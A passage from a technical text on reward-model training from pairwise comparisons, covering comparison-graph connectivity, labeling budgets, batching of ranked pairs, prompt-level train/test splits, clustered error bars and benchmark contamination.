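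Labels leave one arbitrary constant in the rewards for each connected piece of the comparison graph. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) therefore assumes that the graph is connected, and shows that its shape affects how accurately anyone can estimate the rewards.

### A chain, a star and a complete graph

Their result uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per item. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that include the item, and each other entry is minus the number of comparisons between the two items. Shah and colleagues divide the matrix by the total number of comparisons, n. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The second smallest, λ₂, is positive only if the graph is connected, and it is small if only a few comparisons join two large groups.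 For d items and n independent answers about pairs chosen in advance, the total squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate is, on average, at most a constant times

d / (λ₂n).

For example, suppose judges give 72 independent answers about nine equally good items. In a chain, they compare each item with the next, nine times per pair. In a star, they compare one central item with each of the others, also nine times per pair. In a complete graph, they compare all 36 pairs twice. Because the rewards are equal, if we treat every comparison as a one-ohm resistor, the large-sample variance of an estimated reward difference is four times the resistance between the two items.

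| Graph | λ₂ | Variance, compared pairs | Variance, average of all pairs | Variance, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.015 | 0.44 | 1.48 | 3.56 |
| Star | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Complete | 0.250 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All three graphs give equally accurate estimates for the compared pairs. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that the average squared error on the pairs in the data is of order d/n, whatever the graph. The graph's shape matters for pairs that nobody compared. In the chain, the error in the estimate for the two end items is the sum of the errors of all eight links.

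The λ₂ bound exaggerates the difference between the chain and the complete graph. The bound is about 17 times larger for the chain, but the average variance is only 3.3 times larger. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the sum of 1/λ over all nonzero eigenvalues. They prove this for judges who give numerical differences with normally distributed noise. The averages in the table are proportional to the same sum.

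The chain's disadvantage grows with the number of items. With ten times as many items, a star or complete graph needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same total squared error, and a chain needs at least 1,000 times as many. Two large groups joined by a single link have the same problem as a chain. A graph can work well without including every pair. Shah and colleagues recommend sparse graphs called expanders, in which each item appears in only a few comparisons but every group of items has many links to the rest. For 1,000 robot segments, a complete graph has 499,500 pairs, while an expander with ten comparisons per segment has 5,000.

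These results rank the graphs differently from the fractional matching count, under which the star counts as one independent comparison, the chain as four and the complete graph as 4.5. That count limits the error in the average loss on new items, whereas the Laplacian describes the error in the estimated rewards of these nine items. A star is therefore a good way to measure a fixed set of items but a poor way to estimate the loss on new ones.

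The Laplacian result also holds only if the answers are independent. Two full rankings of the nine items contain the same 72 pairs as the complete graph, but splitting the rankings into pairs gives an average variance of 1.48, no better than the chain.

### How features connect prompts

In language-model data, the responses to each prompt normally form a separate piece of the comparison graph, and each response often appears in only one comparison. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate a separate score for every model.

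A reward model links comparisons from different prompts by calculating rewards from features that the responses share. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparing responses A and B gives information about the weights along the difference between their feature vectors. Comparing two recipes that differ in clarity therefore helps estimate the weight on clarity, which is also used to score legal advice. But if the compared responses never differ in clarity, the data can't determine its weight.

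*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends connectivity to any class of reward models. For two candidate models, it divides their average squared disagreement about reward differences in the training pairs by the variance of their disagreement among test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest ratio over all pairs of candidates. When it is low, two models can nearly agree on the training data and still disagree on the test data. If every item has its own reward, connectivity reduces to λ₂. The paper's bound on the squared error in reward differences is inversely proportional to connectivity. The bound assumes i.i.d. comparisons, so applying it to pairs split from rankings requires using a smaller sample size in the bound.

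The researchers also measured connectivity on real data. They trained a separate linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts. The margin in the table is the size of the learned reward differences.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
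| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has smaller margins than the two datasets above it but much higher connectivity, and it led to better accuracy. The four datasets also differ in subject, so we can't conclude from them that connectivity was the cause. In simulations where Pukdee and colleagues varied only how they sampled responses, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

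*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves the likelihood of same-prompt comparisons unchanged. Even with features, the data therefore can't show whether a good poem deserves a higher reward than a good legal answer, though this doesn't affect which response to a given prompt is best. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more practical concern. It argues that training on chosen and rejected responses can lead a reward model to give the prompt too little weight and generalize poorly to unfamiliar prompts.

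### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers could also link prompts directly by asking judges which of two responses to different prompts is better. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model allows this. They also prove that these labels are more often correct than labels from same-prompt comparisons, provided the rewards for each prompt have a symmetric distribution with a single peak and judges make fewer mistakes on pairs whose rewards are further apart. Prompts differ in their average reward, so the rewards of two responses tend to be further apart when the responses answer different prompts.

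Suppose that rewards for each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that the prompts' average rewards also have a variance of 1. A Bradley–Terry judge then picks the better response 72.5% of the time when both responses answer the same prompt and 77.8% of the time when they answer different prompts. However, some of the extra correct labels only show which prompts tend to get better answers, which doesn't help a developer choose between two answers to the same prompt.

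Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models and two prompt datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the human judges and gave 40,000 noisy labels in each setting. They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training on comparisons of responses to different prompts led to better picks than training on comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

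The advantage of cross-prompt comparisons depended on how similar the responses to a prompt were. When the researchers compared the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, reward models trained on same-prompt labels often gave no improvement, while cross-prompt labels helped substantially. When they compared the best response with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons were unnecessary but did no clear harm. Random pairs from the same prompt were about as close in reward as the middle pairs, so the problem could be common in practice.

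The experiments used a simulated judge, so they did not test whether people can compare responses to different prompts. A reward model gives every response a number, so it can always compare a poem with a legal answer, but a person may have no consistent basis for doing so. If the simulated judge learned from same-prompt comparisons, the offsets between its scores for different prompts were also arbitrary.

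### Responses that share their opening text

Responses can also be linked by their wording. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these links with an induced Bayesian network, a graph whose points are all the possible responses to one prompt. Some lines represent human comparisons. Others join responses whose rewards tend to vary together across the reward models that fine-tuning could produce, for instance because the responses have similar meanings.

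Each line gives a probability distribution for the reward at one end when the reward at the other is known. Variances add along a path, so a path with two comparisons of variance 3.29 and one similarity line of variance 0.5 has a total variance of 7.08. The inference distance between two responses is the total variance of the lowest-variance path between them, and a dataset is better if the average distance is lower.

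The theory compares two ways of generating responses. In a "chain-based" set, the model writes each response independently, which is the usual method. The term does not refer to a chain of comparisons. In a tree-based set, the model branches off from partly written responses, so many responses share an opening. In both cases, developers then draw pairs at random for labeling.

A path through the network uses comparisons to jump between clusters of similar responses and similarity lines to move within a cluster. Responses on the same branch of a tree are close together, which makes the moves in the middle of the path less uncertain. For highly diverse tasks with limited data, Qiu and colleagues derive these bounds on the average inference distance for n comparisons, leaving out constants:

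- independent responses: (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α log log n)
- tree: (log n)^(2α) / n^α

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the uncertainty inside clusters falls as the clusters get smaller. For large n, the tree's bound is lower, but it becomes higher once the uncertainty inside clusters is very small. For less diverse tasks, the bounds are the same.

The theoretical advantage is modest at realistic dataset sizes. With 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, the tree's bound is lower by a factor of 1.4. If α is above about 0.64, the tree's bound is higher. The omitted constants could change either result, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the actual uncertainty is lower.

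The result depends mainly on how the theory models a tree. The theory treats responses on the same large branch as very similar and responses on different branches as unrelated, although real similarity declines gradually. It also assumes that the branches start from randomly chosen points among all possible responses. For both kinds of data, it assumes that the noise is logistic, that information along the best path is conditionally independent, that other paths contribute little, and that a trained reward model makes nearly the best possible inferences from the network. The theory does not account for dependence between one judge's answers.

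Qiu and colleagues tested the method on conversation, starting from Alpaca-7B, and on mathematics and dialogue summaries, starting from fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B. For each task, GPT-4 labeled about 20,000 pairs of each kind. They trained reward models on these pairs, used reinforcement learning to improve the language models, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Task | Tree against independent | Tree against starting model | Independent against starting model |
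|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| Summaries (DialogSum) | 58% | 66% | 58% |

The tree method won 65% of direct comparisons on average. Accuracy on mathematics, which doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments, was 36% for the starting model, 43% with independent responses and 51% with trees. The gains are substantial, but they don't confirm the theory's explanation. For trees, GPT-4 was given the shared opening as context and judged only what followed, which may have made its labels more accurate. The experiments also used many prompts, while the theory covers one, and they didn't measure uncertainty in the rewards.

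Even if the theory is wrong, trees reduce the response text a judge has to read by about 21% on average, provided the judge skips the shared openings. There was no reduction for the summaries.

### Spending a fixed labeling budget

The best number of responses to collect per prompt depends on what the budget limits. Suppose judges will compare 36,000 pairs of responses, each in a separate question. Using a new prompt for each pair gives 36,000 independent comparisons, provided the judges' answers are not related in some other way. Asking about all six pairs of four responses covers 6,000 prompts, and asking about all 36 pairs of nine responses covers 1,000. For predicting preferences on new prompts, using more prompts is at least as good as using more pairs per prompt whenever the losses on pairs from the same prompt are positively correlated on average.

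If a full ranking counts as one question, the answer reverses, because a longer list provides at least as much information as any pair taken from it. Labeling time is a better measure than either count because it reflects the judge's work, which includes reading the prompt once and each response at least once.

Let ρ be the share of the variance in a pair's loss that comes from the prompt and is therefore common to all its pairs. Without this common part, a ranking of K responses would be worth K/2 independent comparisons in the worst case. With it, the ranking is worth

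1 / (ρ + 2(1 − ρ)/K).

If reading the prompt takes a minutes and handling each response takes b minutes, the best number of responses is about

K = √(2a(1 − ρ) / (bρ)),

with a minimum of two. Long prompts favor longer rankings, and strong correlation within prompts favors shorter ones. The table shows how many effective comparisons 1,000 hours would buy if each response takes one minute.

| Time to read the prompt | ρ | Two responses | Four responses | Nine responses |
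|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.1 | 26,700 | 25,700 | 21,600 |
| 15 seconds | 0.3 | 26,700 | 21,700 | 14,200 |
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 20,000 | 21,800 | 20,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.3 | 20,000 | 18,500 | 13,200 |
| 4 minutes | 0.1 | 10,000 | 13,600 | 15,400 |
| 4 minutes | 0.3 | 10,000 | 11,500 | 10,100 |

Ranking four responses per prompt is never far from the best choice in these examples. Ranking nine is clearly worthwhile only when the prompt is long and the correlation is low. If reading the prompt took no time, pairs would always be best or tied for best.

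Rankings look better if random judgment error causes most of the variation. In the earlier example of a reward model whose errors are unrelated to the judge's ranking, a ranking of four responses was worth 4.2 comparisons and a ranking of nine was worth 14.1. With a one-minute prompt and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 hours would then yield 20,000 effective comparisons with pairs, 37,900 with rankings of four and 36,600 with rankings of nine.

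They look even better if the same weighted sum of features gives the true reward for every prompt. Only the judges' noise then makes the weights hard to estimate, and sharing a prompt does no harm as long as its responses vary in the relevant features. For responses with nearly equal rewards, fitting whole rankings would give the equivalent of 20,000, 46,000 and 74,000 pairs in the same 1,000 hours. Real reward models probably fall between these cases, because their features capture the reward better for some prompts than for others.

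The calculation assumes that every response takes the same time to read and that judgments don't get worse in longer lists. Shah and colleagues cite advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options, and they expect noise to increase with the number shown. For short lists of fixed length, they prove that asking for the best of several items changes only the constant in the error rate. The value of ρ for preference data is also unknown, so a sensible first step would be a pilot study with several responses per prompt, which developers could use to estimate ρ and measure reading times before choosing K.

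### Choosing one pair per prompt

Choosing which responses to compare can matter more than adding pairs. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues generate responses from 30 language models and label one pair per prompt. A set of small neural networks, updated with each new batch of labels, predicts each response's reward and how uncertain the prediction is. Their DeltaUCB method picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward. DRTS, a randomized alternative, draws plausible rewards from the predictions and pairs the highest-reward response in one draw with the lowest-reward response in another.

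The team used the pairs to train language models with DPO and to train separate reward models. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The language-model results are averages over four benchmarks.

| How the pair is chosen | Responses a judge scores per prompt | Language-model gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
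| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large model against small model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Differences of less than 0.8 points for language models and 2 points for reward models could be noise. DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to or exceeded the method that scores all 30 responses, with only two scores per prompt. They also choose the pair before the judge scores it, which avoids the bias from picking the best and worst responses from the judge's own ranking.

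Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Reward models also did fairly well with random pairs, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more for these models than a large difference in quality.

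The savings apply only to labeling. Generating 30 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, and the experiments scored all of them in advance to make the comparisons possible. The study also did not train on every pair from several responses, so it doesn't show whether one well-chosen pair is better than a full ranking.

### What the comparisons can recover

The choice of comparisons can also change which rewards a model learns, however much data there is. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two separate sources that generate them independently. The reward is then

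log [P(response | winning source) / P(response | losing source)].

Labeling a large model's responses as winners over a small model's fits this description. The reward measures how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one, which may not match its quality. This may partly explain why such pairs produced the weakest reward models in ActiveUltraFeedback. The two responses are not independent when developers create the winner by editing the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data.

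When no set of rewards fits the preferences exactly, the fitted rewards also depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If developers collect only the first two pairs, the best fit puts A 1.39 above B and B 1.39 above C, and predicts that 94% of people will prefer A to C, although only 20% do. More labels on the same two pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

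## Training and testing a reward model on correlated comparisons

Treating the pairs from one ranking as unrelated examples can harm both the training of a reward model and the measurement of how well it works. The usual training method comes from InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022.

### How InstructGPT grouped its comparisons

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass: it fitted the training labels at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They then treated each prompt as one batch element, so that all its pairs contributed to the same update. For a ranking of K responses, the loss is

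−(2 / (K(K−1))) × Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where the sum covers all K(K−1)/2 pairs. The factor in front gives every prompt the same weight. Each batch held 64 prompts, and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons.

Grouping also saves computation. The reward model processes each response once, so nine responses take nine forward passes. Subtracting the rewards for every pair then adds almost no computation. The paper counts 36 passes for separate pairs, one per pair, but each pair contains two responses, so the model would process 72 responses. For 33,207 rankings of nine, grouping reduces the number of responses processed from about 2.4 million to about 299,000.

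According to Ouyang and colleagues, grouping led to "much improved validation accuracy and log loss". They published no figures for this comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Repeated updates and repeated information

Ouyang and colleagues explain the overfitting in a footnote. If every pair is a separate training example, each response can contribute to K−1 separate gradient updates. Their reward model tended to overfit after one pass over the data, so repeating responses within a pass also caused overfitting.

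The ranking B, D, A, C from the first section shows the difference. The partly trained model gave B a reward of 2, A 1, D 0.5 and C 0. Each label pushes A's reward up or down by one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

- A's win over C pushes it up by 0.27
- A's loss to B pushes it down by 0.27
- A's loss to D pushes it down by 0.62

In a grouped batch, the first two adjustments cancel, leaving A with a net downward adjustment of 0.62 before division by the number of pairs. With shuffled pairs, the three adjustments usually happen at different times, and the model processes A's text again for each. In a ranking of nine, each response receives eight such adjustments.

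With plain gradient descent and very small steps, the separate adjustments would add up to nearly the same change as the combined one. But InstructGPT used Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that most updates are similar in size, which means more updates tend to move the parameters further. One pass takes about 519 updates at 64 prompts per batch, but a pass over rankings of nine would take about 18,700 at 64 shuffled pairs per batch.

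Other details from InstructGPT support the footnote's explanation. Even with grouped pairs, training for several passes quickly worsened the validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

Batching solves this optimization problem, but it does not make correlated labels more informative. The dataset contains the same rankings whether or not the pairs are batched together. If the pairs also have the same weights, the total loss is the same, and the order of the pairs affects only the path that training takes. A developer who groups pairs during training still needs to group them when calculating error bars.

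Lambert's book combines the two explanations, attributing the overfitting to correlation between comparisons and presenting the weighting of each prompt's loss as part of the remedy. Weighting stops long rankings from dominating, but it can't be the whole remedy. If every ranking had nine responses, dividing each prompt's loss by 36, the number of pairs, would only rescale the loss by a constant, which Adam largely cancels.

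Reward models can also overfit when all the comparisons are independent. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three items whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first item with the second, but only one of the first with the third. That single comparison wrongly favors the third item with probability 0.27. Whichever item it favors, the training loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between those two items' rewards, so long training produces extreme values. The paper's remedy is to update the labels as well as the model on every pass, replacing yes-or-no labels with probabilities based on the model's predictions.

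The same can happen with a grouped ranking. A model that can give every response its own reward can always lower the loss by spreading the rewards further apart in the judge's order. Grouping the pairs removes the repeated updates but not this tendency, which is one reason to keep watching the validation loss.

### Later training practice

More recently, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that training reward models on pairs for more than one pass can help. Their data had two responses per prompt, so each response normally appeared once per pass. Two passes over such data repeat each response far less than one shuffled pass over rankings of nine. This may explain why extra passes helped, but their models and data also differ from InstructGPT's in many other ways.

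Stanford's guide to its Human Preferences dataset (SHP) gives the opposite advice for data with many repeats. It recommends training for fewer passes and limiting the number of pairs per post. SHP infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and the same comment can appear in many pairs. A post with 50 comments could supply 1,225 pairs. In the guide's example on cooking questions, a model trained on at most five pairs per post did better on most of the closer test comparisons. The example also dropped training pairs with similar scores, so it doesn't show how much the limit itself helped.

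Developers can also avoid repeats by keeping only non-overlapping pairs (four from a ranking of nine) or a single pair per prompt. They should not select the best and worst responses, because doing so distorts the estimated rewards.

Several newer methods process whole lists, but they change more than the batching. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a model that reasons in words before judging responses. Converting the lists to pairs lowered its overall accuracy to 73.2%, but this changed the model's input as well as how the updates were grouped. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) joins all the responses to a prompt into one input and scores them in a single forward pass, instead of one pass per response. A response's score can then depend on the other responses in the list, unlike in an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

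None of these studies compares shuffled and grouped pairs from the same rankings. A controlled comparison would use the same prompt weights, batch size and number of updates, and change only whether each prompt's pairs are grouped or shuffled.

### Why random test pairs are too easy

Suppose developers pool the pairs from many rankings of nine responses and hold out a random tenth for testing. If the training set contains a judge's labels "A over C" and "C over B", the held-out label "A over B" follows by transitivity.

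Of the 36 pairs in the ranking, 8 join neighbors, whose order no other labels can reveal. The other 28 have at least one response between them. For any given response in between, both linking labels are in the training set with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At least

0.81 × 28/36 = 63%

of the held-out labels therefore follow through a third response. Pairs that are further apart have several possible links, which raises the figure to 73%. For rankings of four, it is 43%.

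A reward model that memorized the order of the training responses could get all of these labels right without learning anything about new prompts. If it guessed on the rest, it would score 73% plus half of the remaining 27%, or about 87%. For comparison, InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

A random split can also hide overfitting. Developers often stop training when the validation loss starts to rise. If the validation pairs come from the same rankings as the training pairs, memorization can keep lowering the validation loss while performance on new prompts gets worse.

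The solution is to assign whole prompts to the training or test set before splitting their rankings into pairs. SHP does this with Reddit posts, assigning 90% of them to training, 5% to validation and 5% to testing. Because posts have different numbers of comments, the training set has 348,718 of the 385,563 pairs, slightly more than 90%.

Prompts can be related too, so the unit of the split sometimes has to be larger than a single prompt. The InstructGPT team split its data by user, since one person could contribute up to 200 prompts. In multi-turn data, all the prompts from one conversation should be on the same side of the split. In robotics data, all the segments from one trajectory should likewise stay together. Developers who infer extra labels need to hold out whole chains or ranked lists, because an inferred test label may follow directly from training answers.

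### Testing on new judges

Splitting the comparisons by prompt leaves the same judges in both the training and test sets. The test then measures how well the reward model predicts these judges' preferences on new prompts, and learning their shared habits raises its score. Testing on new judges instead measures whether the model has learned preferences that other people share.

In the InstructGPT study, reward model accuracy fell from 72.4% for labelers included in training to 69.6% for labelers left out, a drop larger than the stated uncertainty. However, the study used only five groups of labelers, of about eight people each if the groups were equal, and any two of the five training sets shared most of their labelers. All the labelers also worked on the same project under the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people outside it.

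Splitting the data only by judge can leave the same prompts in both the training and test sets. If two people rank the same responses and only one person's ranking is used for training, the model is tested on responses it was trained on. Measuring how well the model predicts new people's preferences on new prompts requires a test set in which both the judges and the prompts are new. That can mean discarding rankings in which only the judge or only the prompt is new.

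### Error bars that group pairs by prompt

Even a clean test set contains correlated pairs. The table gives an example of two reward models tested on eight prompts, each with a ranking of four responses. It shows how many of the six pairs for each prompt each model orders correctly.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
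| Second model | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first model gets 32 of 48 pairs right, or 66.7%. Treating all the pairs as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.667 × 0.333 / 48) = 6.8 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors when test questions come in related groups. First calculate how far each prompt's number of correct pairs is from what the overall accuracy predicts, which is 6 × 0.667 = 4. The differences are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Then square them, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of pairs:

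√24 / 48 = 10.2 percentage points.

The clustered standard error is 1.5 times the ordinary one, so these 48 pairs are as informative as about 21 independent ones. The sandwich formula adds up the errors within each prompt and squares the total, which includes the products of errors on different pairs from that prompt. If the errors are uncorrelated, these products cancel out on average and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If all six pairs from a prompt are always right or wrong together, each prompt counts as one observation.

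Eight prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the example uses so few only to keep the arithmetic short. With 800 prompts and the same spread, the two standard errors would be 0.7 and 1.0 points.

A bootstrap gives the same answer by simulation. It draws eight prompts at random with replacement, keeps all six pairs from each, calculates the accuracy, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, and their standard deviation here would be close to 10.2 points. Drawing individual pairs would reproduce the mistaken 6.8. The guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes resampling whole groups as the only procedure that works for every model of clustered data, but notes that it can be slow. Resampling is quick for test accuracy because the reward model has already scored the responses and does not need retraining. Miller considers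 the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, though it is useful for more complicated measures.

To compare two reward models, developers should apply the same calculation to the differences between their results. The first model in the table leads by 4 pairs out of 48, or 8.3 points. Each model's clustered standard error is 10.2 points, and combining the two as if they came from separate tests gives a standard error of 14.4 points for the difference. But both models do poorly on the same prompts. The first model leads by either 0 or 1 pair on each prompt, and the clustered standard error of these differences is only 2.9 points. Pairing the results this way often more than offsets the widening of the error bars that grouping usually causes.

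### How much grouping matters in practice

The size of the correction varies widely between tests. In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times the ordinary ones on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, and 3.05 times on DROP, another with about 16 per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages.

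The benchmark in *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the same structure as rankings of four responses. Four language models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, and an AI judge compared all six pairs of proposals in every set. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11–27%, which is equivalent to losing 19–38% of the sample. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 bootstrap samples under either method because the gaps between them were large.

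The judge in that study compared each pair separately. Pairs split from a ranking are also dependent because a ranking can't contain cycles. Even when a reward model's scores are unrelated to the ranking, by the earlier calculation a ranking of four responses gives only as much precision as 4.2 independent pairs, so the error bars are 20% wider than if its six pairs were independent.

Grouping by prompt does not account for correlation between results from the same judge on different prompts. Suppose 40 judges each rank four responses to 50 test prompts, which gives 300 pairs per judge. By the design effect formula, a correlation of 0.01 between results from the same judge would double the standard error. When each prompt has only one judge, grouping by judge accounts for both kinds of dependence. When several judges rank each prompt, developers can add the variance grouped by prompt to the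 variance grouped by judge, then subtract the variance grouped by each combination of judge and prompt, which the sum counts twice.

Training also adds variation, because a different random seed would produce a different model. A bootstrap over test prompts measures only the uncertainty about one trained model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, use a crossed bootstrap that draws prompts and seeds independently. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) does the same after averaging the results within each prompt, which keeps prompts with more observations from dominating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had only five seeds per condition, so their estimate of the variation between runs is rough.

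*evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates clustered and paired error bars for language-model evaluations from a table of individual results.

### What reward-model benchmarks report

RewardBench 2 mostly avoids dependence within prompts because, in five of its six domains, it counts each prompt as a single success or failure instead of three pairs. A reward model succeeds on a prompt if it scores the one correct response higher than all three incorrect ones. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers and has its own scoring rule. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in total.

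The leaderboard in the paper has no error bars, although some domains are small. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3% on the 160 prompts that test precise instruction following. If the prompts are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the three smallest domains, which have 445 prompts in total, contribute about 90% of its variance. If the Ties score behaves roughly like a proportion, the standard error of the top model's overall score is 1.1 points.

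The top model averaged 84.1% and the second 82.1%. Without pairing, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the published scores alone do not establish which model is better, though a paired analysis of the individual prompts might.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict which response suits a particular user, with one pair for each of 767 to 1,074 questions per domain. It reports error bars of about 3 points either way, calculated as if the pairs were independent. That is reasonable when every pair has its own question and user, but the same formula would make the error bars too narrow if each question had six pairs.

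Accuracy on pairs from the same prompt also can't show whether rewards are comparable between prompts, which matters if developers use the scores to select the best responses from a whole dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training reward models on groups of four rated responses from 5,239 prompts. One version learned both the average rating of each group and the differences within it, and another learned only the differences.

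On 1,123 new prompts, the larger model that learned only differences ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the one that also learned averages. But when each model selected the top 30% of all responses, the second model's selection had a higher average rating, by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160, allowing for variation between prompts and seeds). Developers who plan to filter data this way need to test how well a model selects responses, as well as its pairwise accuracy.

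### Prompts shared by training and test data

Splitting one dataset by prompt does not help if the test prompts also appear in another dataset used for training. Lambert documented a case in an online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, posted under the username natolambert. Some of the leading models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had trained on a collection of 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. Lambert searched for RewardBench prompts that shared a sequence of at least seven words with prompts in the collection. The counts total 673 matches, including 233 in a mathematics subset and 297 in six programming subsets. The programming subsets contain the same problems in different programming languages, so those 297 matches probably come from about 50 separate problems.

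The overlap seems to have been accidental. Part of the collection came from Magpie, a method in which a language model writes its own prompts when given an empty chat template. Lambert thinks the model, Llama 3.1 405B, had probably seen some of the benchmark's prompts in training and reproduced them. He released a cleaned dataset and added a warning to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original. The note counts shared prompts but doesn't measure how much they raised the models' scores. If only the prompt matches, a training comparison reveals less about the test comparison than if the responses match too, but the two comparisons are still dependent.

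Matching word sequences misses paraphrases. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that it can also miss multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Wang examines Skywork's second generation of reward models. Skywork trained the flagship model on 40 million preference pairs with an ordinary pairwise loss but had not released those pairs, so Wang looked for indirect signs of overfitting to JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

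One part of JudgeBench tells the answering model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is correct. The accuracy of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, and the accuracy of four other Skywork models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points.

The result suggests that the flagship model had adapted to this benchmark's format, but does not prove that its training data contained the benchmark. This part of JudgeBench has only 154 questions, so the gap between the two largest drops is 12 questions. Wang describes the test as imperfect and proposes keeping some benchmark data private.

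For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of the prompts from previously unreleased questions by real users and checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. This keeps the benchmark separate from the tests that developers use to judge language models trained with a reward model. Once the benchmark is public, later preference datasets can still include its prompts, so developers have to check each new training set for overlap.
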